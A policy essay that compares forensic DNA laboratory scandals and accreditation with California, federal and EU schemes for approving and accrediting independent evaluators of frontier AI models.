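From 2000 to 2002, Jacqueline Blake of the FBI's DNA laboratory left the contamination checks unfinished in 90 of the 92 cases in which she detected DNA, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The FBI DNA Laboratory* (2004). She prepared the blanks and negative controls correctly and put them through the copying step, but did not add them to the tubes that went into the instrument. The printouts that examiners reviewed showed the same message for an empty tube as for a clean control. The raw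 data would have shown the difference, but Blake knew that nobody routinely looked at it.

Blake skipped the controls for about 25 months. In April 2002 a colleague who had once trained her happened to look at Blake's machine and saw that the expected signals were missing. An earlier clue was that Blake had never had to make an entry in the unit's contamination log. Laboratory staff said they had found it inconceivable that a colleague would skip the controls.

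The FBI removed 29 of Blake's profiles from the national database. She resigned, and in 2004 pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of making false statements in her reports. The retests completed by then had all confirmed her profiles, but in several cases she had used up the evidence, so nobody could retest it.

Yvonne Woods worked at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years. The bureau's laboratories had been accredited since 2004 and gained reaccreditation after an on-site assessment in April 2023, according to its internal affairs inquiry, Hassenstab's *Report of Investigation* (2024). Five months later, an intern researching old sexual assault cases noticed a missing value in one of Woods's files.

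Woods had been altering the results of the step that measures how much DNA a sample contains. When a blank contained DNA, she deleted or lowered the figure, which spared her the work of tracing the contamination. She also deleted figures for male DNA. By February 2024, investigators had identified eight cases in which her reports stated that samples from female victims contained no male DNA, when they contained an amount too small to interpret. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2024) found no evidence that she had falsified DNA profiles.

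Colleagues had found problems in Woods's data twice before. In 2014 a reviewer noticed a missing value and reported it to the technical leader, and Woods was told to fix it. In 2018 another reviewer exported the original data from the instrument and saw that Woods had deleted values. Managers took her off casework, attributed the incident to stress and let her return in November.

The technical leader checked Woods's other work from that year and found no problems. One manager later suspected that the technical leader had looked at spreadsheets on a shared drive, while the altered copies were in the case files. The incident report stayed open until 2021. By the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's count, data were altered in 11 further instances before Woods left casework in 2023.

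By the end of 2023 the bureau had identified 654 affected cases from 2008 onwards, and it was still reviewing Woods's older paper files. More than 1,000 criminal cases are now in doubt, according to JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026). Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025. She pleaded guilty to four in June 2026, and in September a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison, according to AP's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

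The 2018 reviewer caught Woods by going back to the instrument's data. The reviewer also suggested routinely giving that data to reviewers, but the laboratory did not adopt the idea. One Colorado manager told investigators that a quality system catches honest mistakes well but will never catch a dishonest person who knows how to get around it, which is too pessimistic given the reviewer's success. Westword reported that the state public defender's office instead blamed the "systemic failures of an accredited state crime lab".

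The FBI had learned a similar lesson from Blake, and in April 2002 it began requiring examiners to review the raw data behind every negative result. Sixteen years later, Colorado's reviewers still relied on spreadsheets that analysts could edit. Giving the reviewers better data would not have been enough, because Woods made some of her changes after the review.

### Management pressure and concealment

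The District of Columbia's laboratory failed again in 2021, this time because of its firearms unit. Examiners had wrongly linked cartridge cases from two 2015 crime scenes to the same gun, and managers had concealed conflicting findings, according to WTOP's *Cleared to process some evidence again, DC crime lab faces big backlog* (2024). ANAB learned the details from a separate audit of the unit's casework. It suspended the laboratory's accreditation, citing credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team" (ANAB, 2021). A month later, it withdrew the accreditation.

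The laboratory's certificate covered DNA as well as firearms, and local law requires accreditation, so all in-house forensic work stopped. The DNA unit regained its accreditation only in December 2023, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023). Withdrawing accreditation from the whole laboratory was defensible, because an accreditor relies on managers for honest records. But it also left the city without its own DNA testing for more than two and a half years because of an error in a different discipline.

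In the other cases, managers contributed to the failures mostly by rewarding output or overlooking warnings. The FBI accepted Blake for the new DNA work although a colleague who had trained her advised against it. The unit was short of staff, and hiring from outside could have taken two years. In Austin, senior staff lacked a scientific background, according to a University of Pennsylvania study reported by KUT.

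One of Woods's colleagues told Hassenstab that the Colorado laboratory gave better ratings to people who completed more cases and had sometimes set quotas. A former manager said Woods was twice as productive as the next analyst. Analysts typically needed a case record changed once or twice a year, but a colleague who handled the requests estimated that Woods asked him to delete files once or twice a week. She usually asked by chat instead of through the laboratory's tracked request system.

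### Which checks worked

| Failure | Main causes | Check that should have caught it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, to 2002 | Incompetence | Accreditation and external audits | Federal law did not yet require them |
| FBI, 2000–2002 | Deliberate shortcut, staff shortage | Review of each case | Reviewers did not see the raw data |
| Austin, 2010–2016 | Unsound methods, poor training, weak management | External audits | Routine audits missed it, but a special state audit found it |
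| District of Columbia, 2015 | Unsound methods, incompetence | External audits | A special audit confirmed it after prosecutors found errors |
| District of Columbia, 2021 | Concealment by managers | Accreditor's assessments | ANAB acted after a separate audit |
| Colorado, 2008–2023 | Deliberate shortcuts, pressure for output | Review of each case, internal audits | Reviewers caught two incidents, but managers did not find the rest |

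Routine audits uncovered none of the five failures since 2000. This is partly because faults that auditors spot early seldom make the news. The audits were also poorly designed to find deliberate shortcuts. Colorado's internal audits covered three to five cases per scientist, and the scientists chose the cases themselves.

Woods had 10,787 known cases, of which about 6% were on the bureau's 2023 list. If auditors had instead picked three of her cases at random every year for 15 years, their chance of drawing at least one affected case would have been 1 − 0.94⁴⁵, or about 94%. This assumes that the affected cases were spread evenly, but they came in batches. The auditors would also have had to recognise the problem. Some files had visible gaps, but in others Woods had replaced one plausible number with another, which auditors could have detected only by checking the original data, and the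 laboratory had deleted its instrument data from before August 2019.

The bureau has since decided that quality staff or supervisors will choose the cases. It also plans to include full records of later edits in its audits and to retest more finished cases.

### Had the analysts passed their proficiency tests?

In 1994, when Blake was testing blood and semen by older methods, she reported false positives in proficiency tests. The FBI monitored her closely for two months, and she passed another test during that time. Proficiency testing had therefore exposed poor work and led the FBI to correct it, at least for a while.

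Blake left out the negative controls in her DNA proficiency test in March 2000, as she later did in casework. Nobody noticed the omission, and she went on to real cases. A grader who checks only the final profile will pass an analyst who skips safeguards but gets the right profile.

Neither the bureau's corrective action report nor Hassenstab's report gives any of Woods's proficiency results. A manager told investigators that the laboratory takes people off casework when they fail a test, so Woods probably had no unresolved failures, though she may not have passed every time. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of her honesty, because her deletions mostly hid contamination and did not change the profiles. A blind test with a trace of male DNA in a woman's sample might have exposed her. The bureau listed blind testing only as something it may introduce.

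It is unclear whether the analysts in Austin and the District of Columbia had passed their tests. They could have passed while using unsound methods, because the usual tests are easy and laboratories grade their own staff. A pass may also reflect a colleague's ability. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Investigative Report* on another DNA laboratory examined concerns about a "group approach" to proficiency testing.

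### Does accreditation improve results?

Defenders of the scheme can reply, with some truth, that these failures are visible because laboratories must keep records. The FBI used stored data to work out which of Blake's cases were affected, and it checked ten case files from each of her fellow biologists. Colorado staff compared different versions of Woods's spreadsheets and reviewed batches from 40 current and former DNA scientists. That review led to a second corrective action report, but the bureau found no anomalies in the work of the remaining analysts. The intern's discovery also depended on old records, although it came from a research project rather than a quality check.

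Nobody has counted the errors that the scheme prevents, either. The reviewer who caught Woods in 2018 stopped the altered results before the laboratory reported them, and successes like this rarely attract attention. In 2023 the Colorado laboratories were on course to record about 500 quality incidents, and they had only eight or nine corrective action reports open. Staff were clearly noticing problems, but the total includes minor ones and does not show how many would have led to a wrong report. Without better figures, neither defenders nor critics of the scheme can show how large its benefit is.

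None of these investigations compared accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones, but Houston allows a rough before-and-after comparison. By 2007 its police laboratory had gained national accreditation and Bromwich was praising its progress, according to the Houston Police Department's *HPD Response to Final Report by the Independent Investigator* (2007). But the department had made many other changes during his investigation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from accreditation.

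In a fairer comparison, independent scientists would re-examine randomly chosen cases from accredited and unaccredited laboratories without knowing which were which. This would now be difficult in the United States, because any unaccredited laboratories are outside the national database and probably differ in other ways. Researchers could instead retest stored evidence from laboratories that became accredited only because of the law, comparing cases from before and after the 2006 accreditation deadline. They would still have to separate the effect of accreditation from that of better DNA technology.

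## Laws and proposals for approving AI evaluators

Every laboratory that contributes to the national DNA database must meet one set of federal standards, and one agency decides whether to accept its profiles. AI evaluators face several separate schemes, most of them unfinished. California, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on outside checks of AI, the European Union has its own rules, and a federal licensing bill is pending in Congress. The schemes differ in who approves an evaluator, whether anyone checks its competence first, and how much it would lose without approval.

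### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary title, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Assembly Bill 1405 requires registration for certain audits. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

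The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. When it sets its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an organisation can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

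The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and security lapses. The law sets no expiry date for a designation and requires no proficiency test, although the agency could add both. IVOs must report every year on their methods and relevant changes to their funding or governance.

Working groups will advise the agency, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The FBI likewise takes advice on its standards from people who work in DNA laboratories. The conflict of interest in California is different, because the AI companies' engineers will help write the rules for the organisations that check their employers.

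An IVO gains little from its designation. The law does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that an audit followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not decide the case. An auditor without the designation could apparently follow the same standard. The National Research Council committee's 1992 proposal, that courts should hold a lack of accreditation against a DNA laboratory, would have given laboratories a much stronger incentive to become accredited.

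The second law has more force. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registrants pay an annual fee, list any accreditations they hold, describe the standards they apply, and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency does not have to inspect or test auditors before registering them.

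The people on a registered auditor's team must together have the knowledge to do the audit competently. They may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit, and nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the client in the previous 12 months. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor could not examine. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem.

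A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer chooses to have an outside team test its model's hacking ability, the team probably won't need to register.

The DNA scheme checks labs' competence and seriously penalizes those that fail, but California has put the check and the penalty in separate laws. The competence check in SB 813 is voluntary. AB 1405 requires evaluators to register to do covered audits, but they don't have to prove competence to register. A later law could join the two by reserving some covered audits for designated IVOs.

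### Other states and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual third-party audits from 2028. Connecticut is starting with a pilot, and a Massachusetts Senate provision is still pending.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code commits them to using "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer chooses the evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

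The exception for a failed search is practical in a young field, but it weakens the incentive to become qualified. Congress was stricter with DNA laboratories in 2004, giving them two years to become accredited and no exemption if they could not find an accreditor.

### The FRONTIER Act's licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal licence for IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as the latest action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in December.

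A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Each "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments, which would cover models it uses only internally as well as those it releases. A developer is very large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

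The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a company becomes very large, whichever is later. If nobody qualifies for a licence, the duty never takes effect. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the rules take that long and the first licence follows immediately, the first deadline for hiring an IVO will come about 18 months after the bill becomes law.

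Besides testing a model for dangerous capabilities, the IVO assesses the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and protective measures, and judges whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

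Two competent IVOs could agree on what a model can do but disagree about whether its benefits justify its risks. DNA analysts do not make this kind of judgement. They report whether a suspect could have left a bloodstain, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

### Section 3(c) and proficiency testing

Section 3(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lists what the licensing rules must contain, and a proficiency test is not on the list. Applicants instead submit a plan that covers:

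- the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use;
- how they will prescribe corrective actions and check that the developer carries them out;
- how they will keep their methods up to date;
- the technical qualifications of their staff;
- any subcontractors, and those subcontractors' qualifications.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of protection. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

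Taken literally, the second finding may be impossible to make, because an evaluator can detect a weakness and recommend a repair but can't ensure that a developer's model is safe. Another obstacle is the difficulty of building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes. Officials would probably have to settle for a plan that looked reasonable to experts.

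A reasonable plan is also weak evidence of skill, because an applicant could describe an excellent method for drawing out a model's hacking ability and then carry it out badly. The bill lets the Under Secretary make any other rules that are reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. Those rules could require applicants to take a test, such as the one Kalkar and colleagues have proposed, but a later Under Secretary could repeal the requirement. By contrast, Congress required DNA laboratories to take proficiency tests first and required accreditation ten years later.

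The bill also sets no term for the licence, so an IVO would keep it until the Under Secretary revoked it, unless the rules added an expiry date. It does not schedule regular inspections of IVOs like the yearly audits of DNA laboratories.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The last ground suits AI well because a demanding test may become too easy within months.

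An IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable protection. It can keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses, which partly offsets the pressure to please a paying client. But it could also lead them to list every conceivable weakness as a precaution.

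The rule is harsher than the one for crime laboratories, which normally keep their access to the DNA database if they correct a serious error. If one missed weakness means losing the licence, an IVO that discovers its own mistake has a reason not to report it. Officials may also hesitate to find that a model's protection was inadequate if the finding would close one of only a few IVOs.

### Reports and repeat assessments

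At least every six months, an IVO must deliver a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a critical one. The report describes the methods, any limits on the IVO's access, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends.

If the report arrives on March 1, the developer has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. If it takes the full two weeks, the IVO has until March 22 to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the public version but must describe and justify the redactions.

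If new information invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. If the IVO decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

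The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to check that a developer has made corrections, or to follow up on a significant change in risk. This power is the closest the bill comes to checking an IVO's results instead of its plans. It resembles the random reanalysis of finished DNA cases that Peterson and Gaensslen's panel found attractive.

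The power has two weaknesses as a quality check. It is optional, so an Under Secretary could leave it unused for years or use it only after a scandal. The bill also doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat, so the original team may do it and make the same mistake again. If the rules required a second IVO to repeat a random sample of assessments, the Under Secretary would learn how often competent organisations disagree. This would not show which organisation was right, because nobody would know the correct answer in advance, whereas the provider of a DNA proficiency test does.

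### Immunity for licensed IVOs

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. If an IVO carelessly missed a model's hacking ability and the model then caused $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO.

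There is a good case for giving AI evaluators some protection from liability. The largest claims could bankrupt any nonprofit evaluator, and insurers might refuse to cover one. Without immunity, the most careful organisations might be the first to stay out of the market.

But immunity removes the threat of a negligence suit, which would otherwise encourage careful work. The bill's daily fines apply to developers, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for a careless IVO. Immunity is hard to justify unless the licensing system can detect poor work, which a proficiency test would help it do. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability, or make immunity depend on passing regular tests.

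### Work that needs no licence

The bill also requires "large" developers to undergo a separate compliance audit every year. The thresholds for this group are much lower, at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

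The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the protection are good enough. A very large developer needs both reviews. If it committed in its framework to one week of biological testing and did one week, the compliance auditor would be satisfied, but the IVO might conclude that one week was far too short.

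An evaluator can work without a licence in two other ways. A developer must explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether its models will cross its risk thresholds, but the bill does not require the third party to have a licence for this work. An IVO may also subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, and the bill doesn't expressly require the specialist to have its own licence. The specialist must follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO remains responsible for the result.

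This could help small specialist groups. A team of virologists could run the biology tests without hiring the legal and administrative staff that a full licence might require. Public crime laboratories take responsibility in a similar way for the private companies' DNA results that they submit to the national database. However, the people who measure a model's capabilities may receive the least scrutiny from licensing officials.

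| | DNA scheme | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Pending | Enacted, rules due by 2028 | Enacted, registration required from 2029 |
| Who approves | Private accreditors, with the FBI controlling database access | Under Secretary of Commerce | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Check before approval | Inspection of the laboratory | Review of the applicant's plan and independence | Review against criteria not yet written | None beyond the required information |
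| Proficiency test | Twice a year for analysts | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| How long approval lasts | Depends on accreditation and regular audits | No term stated | No term stated | Annual fee |
| What approval allows | Adding profiles to the national database | Compulsory assessments of very large developers, with immunity | Use of the IVO title | Covered AI audits |

### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

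Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

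Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under the bill, evaluators would certify their own fitness for the work and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The president of CTS described similar commercial pressure to make DNA proficiency tests easier, even though test providers need accreditation. AI evaluators would find that pressure harder to resist if they had no outside standard to meet.

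Registration is quick, and it would not exclude a good evaluator whose methods were unfamiliar to officials. It also gives the government less power to reward friendly organisations or punish critical ones. These are reasons to have an independent body make licensing decisions, or to allow appeals, but they don't justify letting evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and it suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

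Several other organisations have proposed schemes that would rely less on the government. The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a tiered accreditation programme, whereas the FRONTIER Act has a single class of licence. Tiers could let a new organisation start with simpler work and move up as it proved itself. Readers would also learn more from an organisation's tier than from the word "accredited" alone, provided that each higher tier required evidence of better performance as well as more paperwork.

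CREST, which accredits cyber-security companies, has an accreditation for AI security testers. Its narrow focus helps clients know what work it covers, as a DNA laboratory's scope of accreditation does. A team that can break into AI systems may not be able to judge whether a model would help someone make a virus, so other fields would need their own schemes. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse, which could give evaluators and their clients a common institution without waiting for a licensing law.

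All three ideas could produce better standards than a government office working alone. But a voluntary scheme attracts evaluators only if their clients value it, and a developer that wants an easy assessment may prefer an evaluator outside the scheme. Crime laboratories had a voluntary accreditation programme before Congress made accreditation a condition of database access, but they could supply evidence for trials without joining it.

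### What an unapproved evaluator would lose

A DNA laboratory excluded from the national database cannot search for a match in another state, however good its testing is. AI evaluators do not depend on one another in this way, because a skilled team with access to a model and enough computing power can test it and publish the results alone. The team can test models already on the market without anybody's approval, as long as it follows the developer's terms of use.

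An evaluator's closest equivalent to a DNA lab's database access is access to unreleased models and a developer's internal records. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to promptly give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report. This could improve access for evaluators like Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

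But a licence alone would not give an IVO access to a developer, because each developer chooses which IVO to hire. A DNA laboratory that meets the FBI's conditions, by contrast, doesn't need the people it investigates to select it. Under the bill, a developer could pass over a demanding IVO and hire a more lenient one with the same licence.

The small number of clients makes this worse. Few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, so an IVO might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. It might then worry more about losing a client than about displeasing the Under Secretary. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the IVOs' number, capacity and independence. A stronger remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign IVOs to developers or limit how long each pairing could last.

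### Accepting reports only from approved evaluators

A regulator can make approval necessary without a shared database by refusing to accept reports from unapproved evaluators as proof of compliance. The FRONTIER Act would do this for very large developers. A report from an unlicensed organisation would not satisfy a developer's duty to hire an IVO, and the developer could be fined up to $1 million per day of violation. Organisations without a licence would get none of this work, and developers would have a reason to avoid any IVO that seemed likely to lose its licence.

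This could be as strong as exclusion from the DNA database, but only if the regulator were willing to reject reports. The FBI has a reason to avoid suspending a laboratory that serves a whole state, and the Under Secretary would have the same reason not to suspend an IVO that assessed two of the largest developers. Section 5 of the bill sets no timetable for replacing an IVO that loses its licence. The rules could set one, perhaps allowing another IVO to finish the work while the developer operated under temporary restrictions.

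Approving evaluators for particular kinds of test would also help. The Under Secretary could then stop accepting an organisation's biology results while still accepting its cyber results. In the District of Columbia, a failure in the firearms unit also shut down DNA testing, partly because one certificate covered both.

Approving AI evaluators has value only if their reports influence decisions. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim notes. Even the best evaluator's report would carry no special legal weight there, so approval would be worth less.

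A sensible rule would require approval for the reports that developers use to show their models are safe, but let anyone submit evidence of danger. An unreliable DNA profile can mislead any laboratory that searches the database, so excluding it makes sense. An unapproved evaluator's report that a model can help make a weapon may also be wrong, but officials can check it, and ignoring a correct warning could be disastrous. The FRONTIER Act would only partly allow such warnings. Members of the public could confidentially report incidents such as stolen model weights or a loss of control, but a worrying test result would not count as an incident.

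Approval would become more valuable if several regulators relied on it, just as access to the national DNA database did when more states joined. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, assessments that an organisation prepared under similar requirements elsewhere. If Illinois, the federal government and the EU did the same, an evaluator could use one approval in all these markets, and could lose access to all of them if it lost that approval. Congress may prevent this, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on AI developers. Its sponsors aim that clause at laws such as Illinois's SB 315.

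## Applying accreditation requirements to an AI evaluation lab

An AI evaluation lab could in principle seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 today, but an assessor would have little guidance on what counts as "competent" staff or "adequate" records in a test of a model's hacking ability. The FBI's standards provide that guidance for DNA work. AI evaluators have no binding equivalent, but three recent documents contain much of the material for one.

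### Three documents to build on

The most detailed guidance is the guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in July 2026. Under the guide, evaluators should define in advance what a test should measure, write a protocol for running it, and record each change to the protocol and why they made it. They should keep complete logs, including those of any AI model used for grading, and record the model version, the company that hosted the model, the version of the test code and all the settings. They should also label each run so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one.

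The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, assessments by subject experts, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than with, for example, an internet search. Much dangerous-capability testing falls into these categories. Capture-the-flag challenges, for example, are usually tests of agents. The network considers many of its practices suitable for agents too, but an accreditor would need more than that. The network also did not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

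The second document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part is useful because the network's guide excludes interpreting results. But NIST's draft is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST accepts can't meet every objective. The network's July guide still linked to the initial draft.

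Under AEF-1, evaluators must have enough technical access for whatever they are assessing, must not be controlled by the developer, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, last updated AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce were early adopters, according to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). However, as Charnock and colleagues point out, AEF-1 does not specify when each type of access is necessary.

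An accreditor would have to turn this advice into rules it could check. For example, the network tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, to look for faults. A written standard could require a second person to read at least 59 failed runs chosen at random. If a fault in the test had caused 5% of the failures, the chance of drawing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The number is debatable, but an assessor needs a specific one to check whether somebody read enough transcripts.

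### The requirements one at a time

The network and NIST mostly cover how to run a test. An accreditation standard would also have to cover who may run it, who checks the work and what happens after a mistake. The table shows how the main requirements for a DNA laboratory would apply to an AI evaluator.

| DNA laboratory | AI evaluator | What an assessor could inspect | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
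| Technical leader who can stop testing | A senior evaluator who approves methods and can withhold a report | Contracts, and records of work that the leader stopped | Yes, if developers' deadlines cannot override it |
| Qualified analysts | Staff who have shown that they can do each kind of test | Training files and practical test results | Partly, because the field has no agreed training |
| Written procedures | A protocol for each evaluation, fixed before the final run | Dated protocols and the reasons for changes | Yes, but evaluators will revise them more often |
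| Identified samples | A record of the exact model version, settings and safeguards | Run records, compared with the developer's | Partly, because the developer supplies the model |
| Case notes and raw data | Full transcripts from the model and the grader | Randomly chosen scores, traced back to transcripts | Yes, if the evaluator can keep them |
| Second qualified reviewer | Somebody who did not run the test checks the data and the conclusion | Review notes and records of disagreements | Yes |
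| Corrective action | A search for the same fault in earlier reports | Error log and corrected reports | Partly, because the evaluator may have lost access to the model |
| Secure evidence | Protection for unreleased models, company secrets and hazardous test material | Devices, access lists and activity logs | Yes, with stricter controls |
| Impartiality | Limits on financial, employment and personal ties to developers | Funding records and staff declarations | Yes, with stricter rules |

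A DNA laboratory's technical leader needs the power to stop work because a director worried about a backlog may push to continue. At an AI evaluator, the pressure is more likely to come from a developer with a release date. The technical leader should therefore be able to report that there was too little time to reach a conclusion. An assessor could ask to see the last few reports that said this. If a busy lab has none, it may have had enough time for every evaluation, or its leader may not be able to use the power in practice.

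Staff competence is harder to specify. The FBI can require university coursework because DNA analysts share a scientific background, whereas a good evaluation team may combine a self-taught security researcher, a statistician and a programmer. Practical tests would be fairer than a rule based on degrees, which would exclude some of the best people and admit others who had never drawn out a model's hidden abilities. Requiring at least two qualified people would still make sense, as long as both were qualified in the work they were checking.

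AI evaluators could keep better records than DNA laboratories. Jacqueline Blake and Yvonne Woods were able to hide their shortcuts for years because reviewers did not routinely see the instruments' original data. An evaluation program can automatically save every prompt, command and answer in storage that the person running the test can't edit. An assessor could then pick ten reported successes and ten failures, read the transcripts, and check whether the scores were right.

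Recording the model's name is not enough to identify it, because the company hosting it may be running a weakened version. The network advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's own scores and to investigate large differences. A standard could also require the developer to supply the model file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes. This would show whether the developer later released the same model, but it would not reveal a faulty setting on the developer's servers.

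### Correcting a faulty evaluation

Suppose a lab gives a model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 40. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the score reaches 50%. A reviewer reading the failed runs notices that the practice computer never started in 25 tasks, so no model could have solved them. The model therefore solved 40 of the 75 working tasks, or 53%.

The technical leader withdraws the score, and staff repair and rerun the tasks. They search their records for earlier evaluations that used the same version of the test code. They can do this only if they recorded the version each time, as the network recommends. They find two evaluations and repeat the one whose model is still available.

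The developer has ended the lab's access to the other model. Staff can remove the 25 broken tasks and recalculate the old score from the transcripts, but they can't run the model on the repaired tasks. Most DNA laboratories in Peterson and Gaensslen's survey kept material that could be retested later. The AI standard could require the evaluator's contract to allow repeat tests for a fixed period after the report. Without that clause, the lab would have to tell everyone who relied on the old score that the lab could not fully correct it.

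### Scope of accreditation

The lab in this example may be very good at cyber evaluations but have no biologists. It could download a set of biology questions, run them correctly and calculate the score, but nobody there could judge whether the questions covered the difficult steps in making a virus, or whether a plausible laboratory protocol would work. It might also lack secure storage for hazardous answers.

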